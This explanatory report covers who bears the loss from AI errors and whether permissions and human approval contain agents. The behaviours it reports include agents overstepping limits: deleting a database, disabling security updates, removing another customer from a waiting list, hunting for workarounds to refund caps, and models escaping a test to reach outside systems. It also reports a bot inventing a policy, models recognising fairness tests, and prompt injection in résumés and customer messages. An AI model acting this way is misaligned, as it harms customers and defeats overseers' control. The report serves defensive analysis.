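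Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 for the fare difference, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

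The ruling is better evidence about a company's responsibility than about language models. Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, so it may well have been an older kind of program. The chatbot also made no decision about the refund, which employees refused. As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court, and Air Canada's defense was weak. The airline relied on its contract terms without supplying them. A company that warned customers clearly, or produced a contract that limited its liability, might do better.

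A later case looks much more like a language model's mistake. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, the company whose programming tool PocketOS used, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the bot had made the policy up. The invented rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before a co-founder corrected it. Nobody had given the bot the power to change subscription terms, but the effect on a customer who believed it was the same as if the terms had changed.

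Courts elsewhere have reached different results on different facts. In June 2025 a user in China asked a language-model app about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The app then insisted the address was right and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it wasn't. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026. It held that the promise did not express the developer's intent and that an AI system cannot act as anyone's representative. Developers in China have to warn users clearly about errors and take reasonable measures against them, but don't have to guarantee every answer is correct.

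The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because both depended on whether the company had been careless. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own rules to a paying customer, and the airline could easily have checked what the chatbot said about them. The Chinese developer ran a general assistant, and the question was about another organization's campus. Neither decision settles what happens when a company gives an agent authority to grant refunds and the agent grants one it shouldn't have. The company would find it harder to deny that it intended to be bound, since it had authorized the agent to settle such claims.

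A product's errors can also harm people who never used it. Two publishers sued in Munich after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described them as running scams. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company liable. The court rejected Google's argument that readers could check the linked sources, much as the Canadian tribunal had refused to make customers double-check Air Canada's website.

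### The lawsuit over Workday's screening software

Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. Workday sells software for hiring and managing staff, and says more than 11,500 organizations use it. In 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Reuters called the case the first broad challenge to the algorithms behind AI screening software, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

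The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for new openings. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers who usually defend employers summarize the plaintiffs' claim that the features rely on historical hiring data. The features seem to be scoring software, and no published account of the case establishes that they use a language model. The case may still decide how courts treat both scoring software and language-model products.

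The plaintiffs rely mainly on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. They have to show that Workday's software produced worse results for older people.

The court has decided several preliminary questions but not whether the software discriminates:

- In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people have to join individually. Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.
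- People who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, and were at least 40 at the time, had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 did.
- In June 2026 Lin mostly refused to strike new claims under California law. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Morse (2026), in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, reported.
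- In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group as well. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two November filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that employers switch on the features, configure them and decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted on the employer's behalf. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case.

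The second argument is fairly strong, at least on Workday's figures. Of about 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, only 112 had enabled one of the three features. But applicants can't see an employer's settings, so they depend on Workday and its customers for proof that the software evaluated them.

Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used the features and from those that did not. This argument is weaker, because most applications for popular jobs end that way whatever software the employer uses. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after those employers enabled a feature. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because, according to Workday, the data it handed over contain no ages.

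### What the hiring experiments found

Researchers can measure discrimination more directly by changing only one detail of an application. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name distinctively common among Black Americans and the other had one distinctively common among White Americans. Each of 14 language models played a hiring manager for 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

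The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models with results on gender favored women, one of them by 5.8 points. An employer that used one of these ten would be treating men unfairly, which anti-discrimination law also generally forbids.

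A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences canceled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. The researchers did not repeat identical applications to measure ordinary variation between runs, so some of the differences may have come from that. If the names caused most of them, many applicants would have lost an interview because of their name, even though the average gap was small.

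In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question explained why earlier studies disagreed about which groups models favor. They gave five recent models job applications, loan applications, and descriptions of emergency patients, again changing only the names. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated each case from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked four cases at a time.

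None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the gap for Black-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places on average, a small but measurable effect that is at least comparable to the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings. A recruiter can remove this order effect by shuffling the list several times and averaging the ranks.

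A model might behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. When the researchers showed models the same application under several names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison by mixing in applications of varying quality, and only 2% of answers then mentioned a test. The models showed no significant preference in the hidden version either.

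The two experiments make it fairly unlikely that current models penalize Black-sounding names by more than a small amount when asked simple questions about short profiles. They provide little evidence about age, which is the basis of the largest group of claims against Workday. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered requests from people aged 25 or 45 more favorably than the same requests from people aged 65, but companies have since moved to newer models. Age is also harder to test than a name, because a real résumé reveals it through graduation dates and career length, and shortening the career to hide age also removes experience.

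### When the stated reasons are wrong

A rejected applicant who asks why may get an explanation that doesn't match the decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They knew which required qualifications each résumé contained, so they could compare the résumé with the model's verdict, its assessment of each qualification and its stated reasons. These often contradicted one another. A product could record that a nurse holds the required license and then reject her for not having it.

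The researchers found little or no bias based on applicants' names, including surnames associated with protected castes in India. The form of the question mattered more, so an employer's choice of question can affect how well a model assesses applicants. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and when a model compared two résumés, its choice depended on which one came first.

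Applicants can also interfere with the result by putting instructions to the model in their résumés, such as to shortlist them. Up to about 96% of these attempts succeeded. Marking the résumé clearly as evidence and stating who may change the rules cut this to below 6%. Employees without the authority to make exceptions succeeded in about 65% of their requests without these safeguards and 1% with them, though the benefit varied by model. Every candidate who gets in this way may take the place of a qualified applicant, who has no way to find out.

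Some attacks left the final decision unchanged but corrupted the reasons the model gave for it. Roy and colleagues check only whether the output is consistent with the résumé and the rules, and make no claim about what happened inside the model. An employer can make the same check. If it sends applicants the model's explanation without comparing it with the file, a rejected candidate may appeal against a reason that had nothing to do with the outcome.

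### Patients, insurance claims and emergency calls

Tests of language models on medical tasks seem at first to contradict the reassuring results from hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments. In one, describing the patient's demographic group changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. In another, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of five commercial models' emergency triage decisions.

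These percentages include changes in either direction, so they can be high even if neither group does worse on average. A patient's sex can also be a good medical reason for a different decision. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so researchers have to submit identical cases twice and subtract the changes that occur anyway. Another study in the same summary, which used patients' actual outcomes as its standard, found harmful changes in priority linked to psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness or substance use, but not to race, language or insurance. A hospital that tests its product only for racial bias could therefore miss these harms.

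Bias can also depend on how clear the case is. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) asked 11 models to set the priority of emergency calls. It used 15 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair differed only in the suspect's race, gender or religious appearance. The models produced 19,800 classifications in two languages. Six pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and the models gave these the same high priority whoever the suspect was. All of the measured bias came from the other nine pairs, where the caller described no clear threat. A police force that tested such a product only on obvious emergencies would therefore miss the bias.

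Health insurers face a related problem in prior authorization, where the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Some groups are sicker than others or need different treatments, so unequal approval rates don't prove a product is unfair. Anterior, which sells software for these decisions, argues in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) that the test should be whether the product performs equally well for every group, judged against cases that people have reviewed. This test avoids mistaking medical differences for bias, but it would not detect a bias the product shares with the reviewers. Anterior is also evaluating its own product.

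These are experiments and a vendor's evaluation, not cases in which an insurer or a public authority harmed someone. We can learn from them which errors to look for, but not how many patients or callers such products have treated unfairly in practice.

### Who bears the loss

In Moffatt's case the company that used the chatbot paid. More often the loss probably stays with the person affected, because several things have to happen before anyone else pays. The company's expected payment for one wrong decision is roughly

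expected payment = *L* × P(person finds out) × P(claims, if they find out) × P(wins, if they claim)

where *L* is the person's loss. Suppose a wrongly refused customer loses $600, one in ten finds out, one in five of those makes a claim, and half of the claims succeed. The company then pays $6 on average, and its customers bear the other $594.

This affects the earlier calculation of when human approval is worth its cost. A check that prevents a $600 loss in one case out of 100 is worth $6 per case if the company counts its customers' losses, but only 6 cents if it counts only its own. Dropping the check can therefore save the company money while leaving the company and its customers worse off overall.

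Few people would pay a lawyer to find out whether software had scored one of their applications. Suing as a group is more practical, which helps explain why both sides in *Mobley* are fighting hard over certification. Infobae reports that if Judge Lin breaks up the age group, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims in a way that leaves them free to sue individually.

Which company pays depends partly on who built the product and who used it. Air Canada ran both the website and the flights, so Moffatt had only one company to deal with. In hiring, the employer can say it relied on the vendor's ranking, while the vendor can say the employer made the decision. A contract between them can settle who reimburses whom, but it doesn't normally take away the rights of an applicant who never signed it. Likewise, Utah's promise not to pursue the named prescriber of an automated renewal should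 not by itself prevent an injured patient from suing.

Insurance mainly protects the company. In May 2025 the insurance market Lloyd's of London began offering policies through a startup called Armilla. According to PYMNTS, the policies cover a business against court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. Such a policy pays when someone sues, so it doesn't help a person who doesn't know about the mistake. Whether a company's ordinary liability policy covers the same claim depends on its wording, including any exclusion for AI.

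### What the law requires of a person

Laws on automated decisions differ in when a person has to take part and what that person has to do. The first three rules in the table are from the European Union.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 | Make the decision, or be available to reconsider it where an exception allows automation |
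| AI Act, high-risk rules | Uses such as hiring, credit, public benefits and emergency calls | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Oversee the system, with the training and authority to override it |
| Product liability directive | Injury and certain other damage from defective products, including software | Products sold from 9 December 2026 | Nothing |
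| California's SB 947 | Firing and disciplining employees | 1 July 2027 | Corroborate a decision that relies primarily on the software |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or job application would usually qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, but these safeguards only help people who know about them.

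The word "solely" could let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every rejection. Regulators' guidance, however, requires the employee to have real influence, including the authority to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In the EU, a vendor therefore can't escape Article 22 simply by arguing that its customer takes the final step, which is close to the defense Workday is making under American law.

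The AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret the results, and override or stop them. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act includes a specific warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company could comply through monitoring if Article 22 allowed the automation. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, so Article 22 remains the main European rule on automated decisions about applicants until December 2027.

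The European product liability directive makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product, including software, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It does not mention human involvement. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A patient injured by faulty prescription software could use it, but a wrongly rejected job applicant could not, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service rather than a product, so a claimant there has to show fault.

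California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that the employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, information that rejected applicants often lack.

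The law covers scoring software and language-model products that produce a score, classification or recommendation. It does not define "primarily", so an employer might skip the corroboration by claiming that the software was only one of several considerations. SB 947 also leaves out hiring, so it wouldn't have helped Mobley. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring.

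PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. A California clinic using Doctronic's system would probably have to keep a clinician in charge of each renewal, however well the system had performed in Utah.

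## Whether permissions can limit the damage

Permissions can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, though they don't make it more accurate. For some jobs, that is enough to make a fallible agent acceptable. A shop can accept an agent that sometimes pays the wrong refund if each refund is capped at $100. Permissions help much less with wrongful refusals, which a payment limit can't prevent.

### What each measure stops

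In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly advised organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Most of the measures that security specialists recommend for agents existed long before agents did. The table shows what the main measures stop and what they leave possible.

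| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | One agent using another's access, and logs that don't show which agent acted | Misuse of the agent's own access |
| Credentials limited to one task, which expire when it ends | Later use of a leaked or forgotten credential | Misuse during the task |
| Separate test and production systems | Mistakes in testing that reach customers' data | Faulty changes that pass the tests |
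| Spending caps | A single very expensive payment | Many small wrong payments |
| Delayed deletion, such as Railway's soft delete | Immediate permanent loss | Records overwritten with wrong values |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Loss of the data and its copy together | Loss of anything newer than the last backup |

If an agent has its own identity instead of sharing an account with other programs, the company can cut it off without stopping them. The agencies want each agent to hold its own cryptographic key and services to refuse any agent or key that isn't in a trusted register. Agents should also be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs, since an agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of a mistake.

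NIST points out that many credentials work for anyone who holds them. An agent that works for ten minutes a day needs its credential less than 1% of the time, but a permanent credential can be used at any time by a thief or by another agent that finds it. If PocketOS's token had expired when the company finished the job it was for, the agent that found it couldn't have used it.

Setting permissions to expire doesn't help much if a service checks them only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permission decisions made when it started. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent can then change customers' accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking every request as it arrives and isolating agents from one another.

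Narrowing the agent's permissions is also not enough by itself. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a credential that somebody forgot to delete. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies tell organizations to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit such weaknesses. The advice is mainly for organizations that train and test agents, but the PocketOS deletion shows why customers need it too. Before relying on narrow permissions, a company has to search everything the agent can read for stray credentials.

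The same goes for backups. A copy with another provider is no safer if the agent can read the password to it.

### What a cap does to the loss

Suppose an agent issues 2,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, those 20 errors cost at most $2,000 a day. Without the cap, one error can cost more than that, for instance if the agent misplaces a decimal point and pays $2,500 instead of $25.

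The number of errors varies from day to day. Even if errors are independent, the agent would make 30 or more on about one day in 50. A shared cause would be much worse. If a software update mixed up two fields in the order records, every refund could be wrong, and the cap would still allow a loss of $200,000. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the daily total:

daily loss ≤ the smaller of (wrong refunds × cap per refund) and (daily limit)

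If refunds normally come to $60,000 a day, a daily limit of $75,000 would rarely interrupt the work and would keep the most that could be lost in a day to $75,000. An hourly limit would stop the payments sooner. The cap should apply to the total refunded on an order, because an agent that can't pay $180 at once might pay $90 twice. Brandwine's experience at Amazon suggests that agents do look for such workarounds.

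A cap on refunds does not stop the agent from refusing refunds it should pay. Suppose the agent also refuses 20 customers a day to whom the shop owes $60 each. The customers lose $1,200 a day, and the shop's accounts show this as a saving. The cap can add to these losses if the payment system rejects a valid $140 refund and the agent tells the customer that the claim has failed. The shop can prevent this by having the system send every rejected payment to a clerk. Someone has to recheck a sample of the refused claims to find the other wrongful refusals.

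### The confused deputy

A cap limits the amount of a payment but not who receives it. An outsider who persuades the agent to misdirect refunds can collect up to the cap each time. Security specialists call this the confused-deputy problem, in which someone without the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to do it for them.

The six agencies give the example of an organization that lets an agent install updates and gives it broad power to change files on company devices. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though the employee had no right to delete them. The agent's credential is valid and its permissions include deleting files, so a system that checks only the agent would allow the deletion.

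Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes two checks that developers often confuse. A capability gate determines which tools an agent may call. Per-call authorization determines whether the agent may make a particular call, with its specific amount and recipient, in the current situation. A shop that puts "issue refund" on the agent's list of tools has set up only a capability gate. The software may also check that the amount is a number and that the account number has the right format, but a refund to a thief's account could pass both checks.

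Mellafe Zuvic built a program, ScopeGate, that checks each call before the tool runs. For a refund, it would ask:

1. Does the company's policy cover this tool?
2. Is the recipient on the list of allowed recipients?
3. Is the amount a valid number between zero and the ceiling?
4. Does the request have a unique key, so that the same refund can't go through twice?

ScopeGate rejects the call if any answer is no or if the check itself fails. It uses no language model. The policy must also come from people or systems that the model can't influence. If the model could add a recipient to the list, the same text that misled it about the payment could also mislead it into adding one.

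Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe, all software that developers use to build agents. Each can restrict an agent to certain tools, but none checks the details of every call against a policy by default. Developers can add this check, but they have to remember to do so. Stripe's servers may also do more checking than its public code does. The audit therefore doesn't show that products built with this software are unsafe.

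Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output that tried to redirect a mock shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal procedure carried out the instruction, while ScopeGate refused because the account wasn't on the list. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and 29 more from a model that could learn from each refusal, and it allowed all ten harmless calls. These tests were small, and ScopeGate's developer designed them. Even if the ten harmless calls had been a random sample, ScopeGate might reject up to about 26% of legitimate calls.

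An early version rejected amounts above the ceiling but let through one kind of invalid amount that was neither above nor below it, a mistake other developers could easily repeat. The corrected version accepts an amount only after confirming that it is within the range.

Checking the recipient and the amount still doesn't solve the update agent's problem, because the right answer depends on who is asking. The agent should delete the logs only if the task calls for it and both the agent and the employee have permission. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST takes a similar view in a post of 27 October 2026. According to NIST, stopping a confused deputy requires several measures together: a record of whose authority the agent is using, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the model, and access decisions that follow fixed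 rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all its principles, so a company can't yet buy a complete system that does.

### When the agent reads what outsiders write

An agent that answers customers has to read their messages, any of which may contain a prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why developers may never be able to rule this out. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies behind the joint advice.

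Websites once had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

Developers can still make these attacks much harder, as Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 attempts suggests. But a company may use a model that resists them less well. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the attack texts, so the rates may not hold for other attacks. Still, a shop with thousands of refunds a day has a reason to choose a cheap model, and it may then depend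 more on limiting the model's permissions.

David C advises companies to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent has. If a company couldn't tolerate that, it may be better off without a language model in that role. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, the refund agent couldn't issue a refund after reading a customer's message, because customers can't issue refunds.

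The shop could instead split the job between a model and an ordinary program. The model would read the message and fill in a form with the order number and a reason from a fixed list. The program would look up the order, apply the cap and pay only to the card the customer used. A misleading message could still produce a false reason on the form, but it couldn't change the recipient. A dishonest customer could still claim that a parcel never came, just as they could to a clerk. The joint advice likewise recommends separate agents for separate functions, such as reading and acting. The shop would lose some flexibility, because the program could handle only the kinds of claim its developers foresaw.

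### What permissions cannot express

Permissions have a similar weakness even when no outsider interferes, because each rule covers only what somebody anticipated. The six agencies describe an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require restarts. The company can forbid this once someone has thought of it. But it may have good reason to postpone an update, such as a busy shopping weekend, so it needs a more precise rule, perhaps a maximum delay of seven days.

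Sometimes the person using an agent can't set the permission that would prevent the damage. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym outside the period the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. Letting customers change only their own bookings would have blocked the removal, but only the gym or its software supplier could have added that restriction. A company that runs a website therefore has to protect its customers from other people's agents as well as its own.

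Narrow access also makes an agent less useful, and sometimes this costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose that, besides the 2,000 refunds a day, the shop receives 140 valid claims a day for between $100 and $200. With the $100 cap, clerks handle these claims, which costs about $290 a day at five minutes each and $25 an hour. If the shop raised the cap to $200 and the agent got 1% of these claims wrong too, the errors would cost at most $280 a day on average, so on these claims alone the higher cap would at least pay for itself.

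But the higher cap would also apply to the other 2,000 refunds, where 20 errors could then cost up to $4,000, twice as much as before. The shop can avoid most of this extra risk with a more precise rule, such as rejecting any refund above the price of the returned item. A well-chosen rule can allow more useful work with little added risk, but someone has to write, test and update it. Granting broad access is quicker, which may partly explain why so many professionals in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey thought agents often get more access than they need.

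### What US banks have restricted

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Some customers had given an assistant their username and password, and some agents seemed to attempt more than customers had asked for. Two unnamed people confirmed to Reuters on 22 October that major banks were blocking such agents, according to Gulf News. Neither Axios nor Reuters found a customer who had lost money this way.

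The blocking of outside agents is well established because several banks have described it openly, but the reports of agents exceeding their instructions come from unnamed people. Citi says it doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions through its digital platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his company blocks unauthorized agents and that he receives a daily report of the attempts, which are still relatively few. Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents, though a spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

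A customer may let an agent log in to their bank account with their password even though the bank's terms forbid it. The bank then can't easily tell whether the customer asked for a transfer or the agent made it without being asked. Mint, summarizing Axios, reports that most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent review a customer's spending but not move money. With read-only access, the bank doesn't have to guess what the customer intended, but the customer can't use the agent to pay a bill.

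A month later, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized banks were also restricting their own agents (*Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, BNN Bloomberg, 23 November 2026). The banks were reacting to the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems, although no bank had suffered anything similar.

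The Hindustan Times version gives the number of sources for each claim. Four said banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and the activities and systems open to them. Only one said banks were limiting how long agents could keep working, and one said banks were limiting how much work an agent could do. Three also said that some of the controls had existed before and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. All the sources were unnamed, and the story doesn't identify any bank that took these steps. It is decent evidence that banks have become more cautious, but it doesn't show how many have changed their systems or whether the changes prevented any damage.

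The banks' measures closely resemble the joint advice, except on the important question of which tasks to give agents. The six agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but Reuters reports that all the major US banks use them in areas such as payments and wealth management. The agencies want organizations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. The banks seem to be betting that tighter permissions make riskier work acceptable now. Neither the agencies nor the banks have published measurements that would show who is right.

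Banks are also reviewing "kill switches", which disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems. Loan processing and fraud detection have to continue after an agent is disconnected, and one source said banks were testing backup processes for this work. A small shop that has let its refund clerks go faces the same problem, because it can switch off a faulty agent within seconds but then has nobody to pay refunds.

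## Whether human approval catches the errors

People who approve an agent's actions catch some of the harmful ones, and they catch more when the request includes the relevant facts. Even in the best result of a 2026 experiment, reviewers who were shown all the relevant facts approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, so a company can't assume an agent is safe just because a person has to approve its actions.

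### Before, during and after

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop", who set the goals and review overall performance. A person can check an agent's action at three points, each with its own requirements.

| Form of review | Information the person needs | Time | Power |
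|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The exact action, the original instruction and the earlier steps that matter | Enough to check the facts | To refuse without being blamed for the delay |
| Intervention during a run | A live view of what the agent is doing | Enough to react before the harmful step | To stop the agent and cut off its access |
| Review afterward | A complete record that the agent can't edit | Enough to find the error while someone can still undo it | To reverse the action and tighten the agent's limits |

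Approval beforehand helps only if the agent asks in time, and in AuthorizationBench, agents that overstepped often asked only after the first forbidden action.

Intervention works only if someone is watching at the right moment. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people would watch closely for that long, and PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds. An engineer in Vorwerck's customer stories runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. But when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, he goes through its work piece by piece before it goes out.

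Users also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified for Anthropic, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users interrupt more often, but this doesn't show that they stop more harmful actions.

According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agent usually works from start to finish, and the user inspects only the final result. The user can then miss an action that leaves no trace in the result, such as reading a private file on the way to a correct answer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, users wanted to know whether they could undo an action and work out later what had happened. The final result rarely shows whether they can do either.

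Checks of finished work don't always involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examined agent-written pull requests in popular public projects. Agents alone reviewed 59% of those with a recorded review, and people left a review on only about 16% of all the pull requests.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a clerk approves or refuses 200 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each, which takes 33 minutes. If one request a day is harmful and the clerk misses 30% of harmful requests, one gets through about every three days. In general,

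harmful actions that pass per day = *N* × *q* × *m*

where *N* is the number of requests, *q* the share that are harmful and *m* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer misses. Over 250 working days, the clerk in this example would let through about 75.

The clerk could spend longer on each request. In an experiment described below, reviewers who saw the full evidence typically took 33 to 39 seconds per decision. At that pace, though, the clerk would need about two hours to review 200 requests.

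Attention also seems to decline over a session. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who got that far may have been quicker and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day would pass 50 in the first half of the day.

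### Asking only about risky actions

A company can reduce reviewers' workload by asking for approval only when an action is risky or irreversible. Software or another model must then recognize which actions those are. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Even a competent reviewer can't catch a harmful action if the software classes it as routine and doesn't send it for approval.

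Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of its automated check. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. A slower second stage, which reconsidered the flagged actions, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the check sent flagged actions to the clerk instead of blocking them, and the clerk still missed 30% of the harmful ones.

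| What the clerk sees | Requests a day | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 30% |
| What the fast stage flags | About 18 | 35% |
| What both stages flag | About 2 | 42% |

More harmful actions pass with each filter, because the software's misses add to the clerk's. But the clerk also has far more time for each request. With the fast stage alone, the same 33 minutes allow nearly two minutes per request, and filtering would be safer than asking about every action if the extra time cut the clerk's miss rate from 30% to below 25%. With both stages, the rate would have to fall below 16%.

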